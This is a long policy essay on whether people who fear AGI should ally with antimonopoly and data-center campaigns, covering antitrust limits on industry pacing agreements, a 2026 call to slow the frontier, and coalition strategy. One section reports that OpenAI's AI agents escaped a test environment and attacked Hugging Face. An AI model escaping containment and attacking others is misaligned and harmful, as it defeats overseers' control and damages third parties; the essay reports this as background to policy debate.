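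In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue for a much bigger change. Like Deogin, they think the harm does not depend on how well the technology works. Whoever deploys AI in hiring, banking or criminal justice gains power over the people it is used to judge, who often cannot see how a decision was made or contest it. They would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful.

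They are mostly dismissive of fears about AGI, however. One chapter, *AI's False Gods* (2025), treats AGI as a myth that helps companies attract investment and makes their plans seem inevitable, since if one company doesn't build it, another supposedly will. Parts of the report are now outdated. It said that profitable uses of AI were not even on the horizon, but Anthropic's revenue has soared since then. This mistake doesn't undermine the argument about power, and correcting it may even strengthen the argument, because a technology that works well gives its owners more control.

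Their program, which another chapter, *A Roadmap for Action*, sets out, would affect frontier development more than Narechania and Sitaraman's. Among other things, it would:

- bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which applications are built, and make big technology companies spin off their cloud businesses
- stop chip designers from investing in AI developers
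- force companies to delete models that they trained on improperly obtained data, as the FTC has done in a few cases
- prohibit foundation models in nuclear facilities, military systems and other safety-critical settings until they pass traditional safety tests
- stop or slow the construction of data centers until there are protections for residents, electricity customers and the environment

Some of these measures could delay AGI, and Brennan and colleagues say that people cannot fight the technology oligarchy without rejecting the industry's present course toward large-scale AI. That makes them much closer allies for someone who wants delay. But they want society to take a different course, whereas someone who fears AGI may want the same technology to arrive later and more safely. Under the proposed halt to data centers, construction could also resume if developers met certain conditions.

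An earlier antitrust essay for the AI Now Institute described its position as "not a Luddist posture". The writer thought the industry's obsession with scale had no good technical basis and mainly protected the largest companies. The essay proposed a new theory of harm, under which regulators would object when a company pools its chips, data and money to occupy a new field before anyone else can. While most antitrust arguments concern prices or excluded rivals, this one concerns the rush to scale up, which also alarms many people who fear AGI. However, no authority in the cases the essay reviews had accepted a similar theory.

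The socialist magazine Jacobin has published opposing views on data centers. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) supports a moratorium, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, but only as leverage to win democratic control over AI. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop. Both articles seek democratic control, and neither treats delay as an end in itself. A group that uses a moratorium as leverage must be willing to lift it once its demands are met, and at that point the campaign could stop being useful to someone who fears AGI.

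### How far the shared cause reaches

Deogin's argument explains why the same companies appear in disputes about very different harms. They decide what to build and when to release it, and they have a financial reason to resist interference, whatever its purpose. Supporters of privacy rules and supporters of limits on dangerous capabilities face many of the same lobbyists. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that two thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

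The harms may also be causally linked. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracies, then to failures of coordination, and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI, though they do not estimate how likely either is.

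Still, people can oppose the same companies without sharing a goal, and corporate power is a poor explanation for several of AI's dangers.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the models. If someone used such a model to design a biological weapon, breaking up the developer would not recall the copies. Deogin could fairly reply that a company made the decision to publish. But once the model is published, the danger comes from too many people having the capability, and Hadshar acknowledges that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had it. Narechania and Sitaraman raise a different doubt, that open models are an imperfect substitute for other forms of competition.

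A government could also build AGI itself. Taking power from companies may mean giving it to officials, and Hadshar warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for people in government to do so. In a scenario Hadshar invents, fear of China leads the US government to bring all American AI development into one classified project. Executives of the leading company get seats on the project's council and supply the AI systems that advise it, and they gradually gain control of its decisions. A campaign against private monopoly would do little against such a project, because the government would have created it.

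An antitrust authority would also have no grounds to act against a reckless newcomer that has no market power but builds something dangerous. Building such a system becomes easier for small companies as algorithms improve. At the rate Carlsmith used, a model that only the largest companies can train today would need an eighth as much compute in two years.

Accountability would not solve alignment either. A publicly owned laboratory that was fully accountable to voters could still build an AI system it could not control, and voters might want it to develop AI faster.

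*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) suggests that concentration alone does not establish that there will be a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Unaccountable power explains why nobody stops a dangerous project, but often not why the project is dangerous, because the reasons can be technical and unrelated to who owns it. If so, the shared-cause argument is strongest as a case for letting outsiders inspect and halt the work of any developer, public or private, large or small. It is a much weaker case for breaking companies up, since that creates more developers without making any of them answer to the public.

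### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

People can support the same policy for different reasons. In a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements". One person may want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on them, and a third because an obscure plant might contain a useful drug. All three can vote for the same law without conceding anything about their fundamental values. Sunstein thought that courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, since people who had to settle their deepest disagreements first would rarely decide anything.

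Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in a 2021 paper, *Bridging the gap*. They worried that the division between researchers who studied near-term and long-term problems would hinder policy that both needed. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected projects that would benefit both, while keeping their separate perspectives. Deogin found this too narrow and wanted a broad political coalition based on a common analysis of power. But the narrower proposal is easier to defend, because it does not depend on the common analysis being true. An antimonopoly group and a person who fears AGI can both ask an authority to separate a laboratory from a cloud company, even if corporate power has nothing to do with extinction.

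*Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar approach. The book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but its supporters say they will gladly work with people who have other concerns or different politics. Their model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and negotiated nonproliferation treaties while each remained a threat to the other.

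Agreements of this kind already exist in AI policy. According to Transformer, both the ethics and the safety camps supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Both also want mandatory evaluations of AI systems. But a reader of Deogin's essay predicted that the two camps would disagree seriously about what to test if they designed these evaluations together. A law can require an evaluation without specifying what to test, which leaves that decision to whoever carries it out.

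Müller and Spielkamp see a deeper obstacle in a way of reasoning common among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. They share the concern about corporate power and say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the argument that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any present harm because extinction would cost an almost unlimited number of future lives. An ally who reasons this way will always put extinction first when the two concerns conflict, so Müller and Spielkamp consider the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as one side keeps this method.

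The objection applies to some people who fear AGI but not all. If the risk is as high as Evan Hubinger estimates, even someone who cared only about people alive today would have reason enough to act. Such a person could give human rights full weight and still be terrified. But Müller and Spielkamp are right that an incompletely theorized agreement gives neither side a reason to stay once they want different policies. Someone who fears AGI might next ask that AI developers be allowed to agree on a slower pace, which could require an exemption from antitrust law that antimonopoly groups oppose.

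## The view that a few cooperating firms are easier to slow

Some people who fear AGI would rather see the leading companies cooperate than compete. They want the companies to agree to limit the pace of AI development, and they expect a few companies to reach such an agreement more easily than many would. They therefore think the campaign against concentration does harm, because breaking up companies increases the number that have to agree, and antitrust law may forbid the agreement.

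The letter asking an authority to undo a merger of two AI laboratories illustrates both problems. While one company owns both laboratories, its chief executive can tell them to slow down. Once they are separate, slowing both would require an agreement between competitors, who could be taken to court for making it.

### Why the number of developers matters

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and may not delay AGI much. Anthropic made this point in a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors). It said that pausing alone would only change which company was in front, but that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists Anthropic's requirements for such a pause. Well-resourced laboratories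 in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Coordinating a slowdown gets harder as the number of developers grows. Four developers form six pairs of rivals that have to trust each other, while twelve form 66. A shared inspector would reduce the checking to one inspection per developer, but every developer would still have to accept the same terms. If a single capable developer refused, the others could abandon the agreement.

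Companies may also find a joint slowdown profitable, because they spend so much on training and research. If all the leading developers cut this spending together, each would save money without losing customers to the others. That would give them a selfish reason to keep the agreement, but it is also why regulators distrust such agreements.

The record so far suggests that having only a few firms helps but is not enough. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, even though only a few companies were at the frontier. According to Felstead, none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

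Concentration within one country also does nothing about developers elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An agreement among American companies would therefore not slow the global frontier for long unless China joined the agreement or fell further behind.

### How the law treats an agreement to slow down

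Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains trade a little. A Section 1 case against a pacing agreement would raise three issues.

The plaintiff would first have to prove an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. Felstead notes in an earlier, longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that courts have refused to find a violation in tacit coordination, where rivals merely watch and adapt to one another.

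The court would then choose a standard. It judges most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But it treats a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the reasons for them. A promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like a restriction of output. According to Holland & Knight, the choice of standard would decide the case, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a plain restriction of output.

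Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Under that ruling, defendants may argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. AI companies defending an agreement to slow development would have to make an argument very similar to the engineers'.

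They could reply that courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement per se when they have little experience with its type, or when the industry could not offer its product without some cooperation, as in college sports. Felstead also suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer, and the difference is largely one of scale.

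A company's lawyers might advise against a pacing agreement even if they thought it could survive in court. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages, and state attorneys general can sue when federal agencies choose not to. Years of litigation would be expensive for a company already giving up revenue by slowing down.

### Why an effective pause is hard to defend

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and the other developers are told and pause their own similar work. They investigate the problem and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, and Felstead assesses how risky each would be under antitrust law:

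| Version | What happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to have models tested, report failures to one another and pause | High, because they jointly restrict output |
| Common auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real, because one company's failure stops another's work |
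| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders developers to pause | None from the pause itself |

A voluntary pause is safe in court but achieves little. A stronger pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify others, inspections and some penalty for cheating, but all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The companies would be safest legally with a vague understanding, which they would also find easiest to break.

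A company can face this difficulty without a formal pact. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help, so Felstead thinks that keeping the promise could amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output.

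Existing protections don't help much. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual harm for companies that notify the government. However, it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, so it probably would not cover a pause. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew guidelines under which they presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose participants together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026 but had issued no replacement by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

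Restoring the old guidelines would not protect the leading AI developers anyway, because their combined market share is too large. So while concentration makes a pacing agreement easier to negotiate, it also makes the agreement harder to defend.

### The 2026 call to pace the frontier

This problem became public in September 2026. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, along with the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed three steps:

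1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. The second step is the pacing agreement, under which, Holland & Knight explains, companies might have to pass certain safety tests before developing a model beyond a given capability, or might limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

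Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. People have interpreted this request differently. Miller describes the waiver's purpose as letting laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, but a waiver to talk about safety is much narrower than permission to agree on such limits.

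The heads of three rivals endorsed the essay almost at once, which fits the idea that a small group can agree quickly, but their endorsements committed them to little. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators and said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not reassure people who worry about what companies do with models internally.

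OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been talking about safety for several weeks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. But the talks seem to have been about safety measures rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

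### How concern about concentration became an argument against slowing

Many opponents accused the companies of trying to protect their market power. President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX" and the companies' move a conspiracy that favored China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, according to Fat Tail Daily's *The Black Box Problem* (2026). In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

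American antitrust officials were also discouraging. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, as saying of the companies' requests, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." It also includes the views of two enforcers from the Biden administration. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products.

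Kanter's answer works for sharing information about threats but does not help companies that want to agree on a slower pace. Khan's answer is also incomplete, because product laws mostly apply when a company sells something harmful, and Amodei was worried about models that might cause a disaster before anyone sold them.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint says that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. That argument follows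 the reasoning of the *Professional Engineers* case.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. They say the coordination happened largely on September 12, when the other executives publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which the leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Supporting an essay is much less than promising to do what it proposes. A real slowdown needs a detailed, verifiable agreement, and signing one would have made the companies easier to sue.

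The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but they call a private agreement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking Congress or federal agencies for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

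Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, antimonopoly campaigners at the Open Markets Institute, took a similar position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in Washington Monthly in October, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but offers a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

These critics had different goals, but suspicion of large AI companies gave them all a reason to reject the same proposal. Trump wanted America to win the race, the plaintiffs wanted accountability and the value they had paid for, and Hanley and Rao wanted less corporate power. Someone who had supported antimonopoly campaigns to delay AGI would have helped spread that suspicion, and would now see it used against the most prominent attempt at a slowdown so far.

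It is harder to say how much antitrust law itself held the companies back. Trump's opposition had more to do with China and disbelief in the danger. The companies also seemed in no hurry to settle the legal question. On September 17, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting and that none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). But Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7 AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Even without the legal problem, they would have had to agree on limits that none had publicly accepted.

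### Guidance and exemptions

The mildest way to reduce the legal risk would be new guidance. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, and Woodward said the government was considering an update for AI. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their powers. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and a new administration can reverse the guidance. The 2014 statement is also about sharing information, which is very different from agreeing to delay a product.

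An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would give companies more protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress was still working on that bill in late November. The Banks–Schiff proposal, as reported, would not let companies agree on a slower pace.

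Felstead has suggested that Congress could amend the law on joint research to permit pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, because the industry is concentrated and agreements between competitors deserve suspicion.

The argument against even a narrow exemption is that the companies would help decide what counts as safe. A company that helps set the threshold for releasing models can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. A threshold that requires expensive testing may be easy for Anthropic or Google to meet but ruinous for a startup. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the proposed evaluators might not be independent, noting that Anthropic agreed to pay one of them, the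 consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

Someone who cares only about delay might not mind if an agreement benefited a few large companies, as long as they really slowed down. But companies that control the terms can use the agreement to keep out competitors while continuing their own most dangerous research, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a real slowdown.

### Slowing by law

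If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed a specified capability threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though in June 2026 nothing suggested that such a law was imminent.

It would also meet much of the antimonopoly objection, because elected officials would set limits that the companies would have to follow. Amodei's position is closer to this than the dispute over the waiver suggests. The September essay said regulation was the most effective way to pace the frontier because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate, but proposed voluntary standards in parallel because passing laws takes time.

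In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei went further and asked Congress for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

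A legal limit would not end the argument about concentration. Ferguson objected to regulation combined with an exemption, but others see regulation alone as a barrier to entry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objected that regulation lets laboratories that can afford large legal teams write the rules and shut everyone else out. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulator. Congress could address part of the concern about barriers to entry by applying the limit only to the most capable models, but a startup that reached the frontier would still be subject to it.

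The bills under discussion in late 2026 were weaker than a limit on the pace of AI development. Senate negotiators considered requiring developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions and letting the government sue to block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But a model can be dangerous before its release, especially if its developer uses it to build the next one. Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so even a modest bill might not become law.

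Even with a law, having few developers may help, because someone has to check that they comply. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. From the outside, a data center training its own successor looks just like one answering users' questions. Inspectors therefore have to work inside the companies, and a government could more easily place capable teams at five companies than at fifty. Access is a problem even with so few. Zvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

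A law, however, would not require every company's consent. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the call to slow down, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A mandatory waiting period would have bound both companies and any new laboratory created by a break-up.

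## The strategic case against borrowing other people's causes

A law that bound every developer would need votes in Congress, and people who borrow other causes expect to win votes by doing so. Some who also fear AGI, or who just want AI regulation to work, think the borrowing will do more harm than good.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the fullest case against borrowing other people's causes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht was answering advocates who had given up on quietly persuading experts and officials and wanted a popular movement instead. Leicht expected warnings about loss of control to attract too few people, so the movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. Most of Leicht's objections therefore also apply to someone who asks a competition authority to undo a merger because they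 fear extinction.

### What direct warnings had achieved

The usual answer to Leicht is that warnings about extinction had not worked. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, by asking 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

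The test ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would move to act. A popular worry can still produce little political pressure. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the solution and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

John Sherman, who runs a media project on AI risk, told Transformer in spring 2026 that people in AI safety had to "take side roads to get to the destination" because they were stuck. That was fair then, but it has been less true since the attack on Hugging Face and the laboratories' call for a slower pace.

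### Demands that go out of date

People join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they judge it by whether it wins those demands. Leicht thinks this makes a movement hard to redirect, because members may see a change of demands as a betrayal. But useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. For example, a campaign might have asked for limits on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By 2025 Leicht considered such thresholds unworkable, partly because developers no longer relied only on more training and could also get better results by giving a finished model more computing power for each answer.

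A campaign's progress is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their members why. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories may increase that risk. For example, a company under pressure might keep its best model for internal use instead of releasing it.

Leicht's example of a movement tied to one demand is the campaign for Brexit, which united people with very different motives but could not easily carry them over to another issue. A reader replied that much the same coalition had since re-formed under the same leader, who now argued that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement to pause AI could likewise survive by repeatedly enlarging its goals and blaming AI companies for each failure, though the reader agreed that this rarely produces good policy.

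Antimonopoly groups have less trouble with this, since breaking up a company means much the same thing from one year to the next. But an ally who backs a break-up to slow a laboratory might decide two years later that the break-up would start a race, and the group would have no reason to drop the demand. Researchers could test Leicht's prediction by checking whether groups that campaigned for a threshold revised it when it went out of date, and whether they lost members as a result. Leicht does not make this comparison.

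### Who decides what the coalition asks for

A movement that recruits people through their anger at corporations may end up adopting their priorities. Many of its members will care more about technology companies, bias or the environment than about extinction, and their demands will be easier to explain than demands about extinction. Legislators can then respond by passing an AI law that does little about dangerous capabilities. Leicht expected the populist mood before the 2028 election to make this more likely.

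Some opponents of corporate power openly want to move the debate away from superintelligence. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, urges organizers to build campaigns around "populist resistance to corporate concentration of wealth and power" and does not want legislative races to turn into "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence".

Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), applies the argument to the data center moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. Its supporters worry about jobs, wealth, the environment or extinction, and nearly all the other concerns have bigger lobbies than extinction. When negotiators have to compromise, Leicht expects them to drop the demands that only people who fear extinction make. The resulting law might make it harder to release AI products but leave companies free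 to develop dangerous models internally. Politicians facing primaries would also prefer a quick domestic victory to a long wait for a treaty.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, thinks that others have repeatedly exploited the people who fear it (*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, 2025). By his account, these people first called their cause "AI safety", and groups concerned with misinformation and biased algorithms took up the name to share in its scientific prestige. The original users moved to "AI alignment", and outsiders adopted that too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which didn't catch on. Landau-Taylor thinks the group is easy to exploit because its members agree that something must be done but disagree about what.

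Losing a name matters less than losing control of a law, and the more damaging episodes in the history Landau-Taylor recounts involve the AI industry rather than its critics. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of AI inspired the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor concludes that warning people about superintelligence also advertises it, and predicts that a government that believed the warnings would fund military research instead of stopping AI development. If so, borrowed causes have an advantage, because a competition authority that hears only about prices and shut-out rivals gets no new reason to want AGI built.

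*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers the worry about losing control of the movement by arguing that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway, so people who fear extinction should join it and steer it. They would do the damage Leicht predicts only if they had enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to shape it, which the reply argues is unlikely. Leicht agreed in the comments that the movement would happen regardless, but thought this combination quite plausible, since popularizing a slogan takes less influence than getting a complicated policy into law. The harm would fall mainly on the position of people who fear extinction and had joined the movement.

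Both sides can find some evidence in the moratorium bill. It would restrict exports of advanced chips, as many people who fear AGI want, and its findings open with quotations about job loss and extinction. When a reader of the magazine Asterisk pointed to those quotations, the writer replied that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. Leicht's prediction is about a later stage, when legislators trade clauses for votes.

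Leicht concedes in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that safety advocates contributed to Sanders's position on AI, though Leicht finds it hard to tell how much. Leicht also concedes that broad coalitions are good at stopping things. Artists in Nashville and people who fear extinction both helped defeat proposals to block state AI laws, although they agreed on little else. This matters because opposing concentration often means stopping something, such as a merger or a cloud company's investment, and a coalition can do that without first agreeing on how to regulate frontier models.

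### Measures that miss the danger

Even if a coalition wins the measure it wants, that measure may do little about AGI. In March 2026, an opponent of the moratorium who wanted a treaty against superintelligence argued that a full year without new construction might delay the most capable models by only a few months. Existing data centers would keep running, researchers would find better uses for them, and companies would build up energy supplies for when construction resumed. The figure was a rough guess, but stopping one input does leave developers free to improve the others.

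Construction can also move elsewhere. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* (2026) contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons programs, which depend on rare materials that governments can control. Data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are fairly easy to restrict. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction in the region continued, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Singapore example doesn't show how much the region would have built without the pause, so some construction may have been prevented rather than moved.

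Residents who oppose a data center get what they want if it is built elsewhere, but people who fear AGI do not. However, a commenter on *Why Not Take the AI Fight to the Ground*, the proposal to add a clause on untested models to a county's ban, thought residents cared about more than local effects. In the commenter's view, many were angry about job loss and the power of technology billionaires, and fought data centers because they had the most influence there.

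Karpf similarly defends data center campaigns as a "bankshot", a billiards shot that bounces off the cushion to reach its target. A local victory may do little about AI directly but could upset the status quo and make other changes possible. That is a good reason for residents to fight where they can win, but someone who wants to delay AGI benefits only if those other changes happen and affect frontier development.

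Leicht thinks a partial victory could be worse than none. In climate policy, any cut in emissions helps a little, so an activist can welcome a weakened law. But if only the United States stopped building, Leicht expects chips, money and researchers to move to other countries, possibly beyond the reach of democratic governments. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that this argument assumes it matters who wins the race, whereas many supporters of a pause expect the race to end in extinction whoever is ahead. Some would gladly accept the delay from a moratorium that lacked everything else they wanted. Evidence about where data centers are built can show whether development moves abroad, but not how much worse that would be.

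### Partisan backlash

The opponent who expected a delay of only months also objected to supporters of the moratorium allying with campaigners against data centers, many of whom rely on claims about water and energy that this critic considered wrong. If the public came to associate AI safety with those claims and with left-wing populism, opponents could dismiss later, better-designed limits on compute as environmentalism in disguise. The critic pointed to the technology industry's reaction against progressives in 2024, which still influenced AI policy through people such as David Sacks.

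Some politicians reacted as this argument predicts. Leicht reports that moderate Democrats, including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the moratorium within hours, in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expected other moderates to condemn it too, as an easy way of showing they were not against technology. Republican Senator Josh Hawley, however, expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns.

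Voters had not divided along party lines in the same way by mid-2026. Spotlight PA (2026) reports a survey in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. That put conservative Republicans closer to Democrats on this question than moderate Republicans were. If supporting Sanders's bill provokes a backlash, later surveys should show Republican opposition to data centers falling while Democratic opposition holds. People who fear AGI would have more reason to worry if Republican support for safety rules fell too.

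*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) suggests that political argument about AI need not polarize people. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. People responded more to statements that went against their existing views, which brought opinions closer together.

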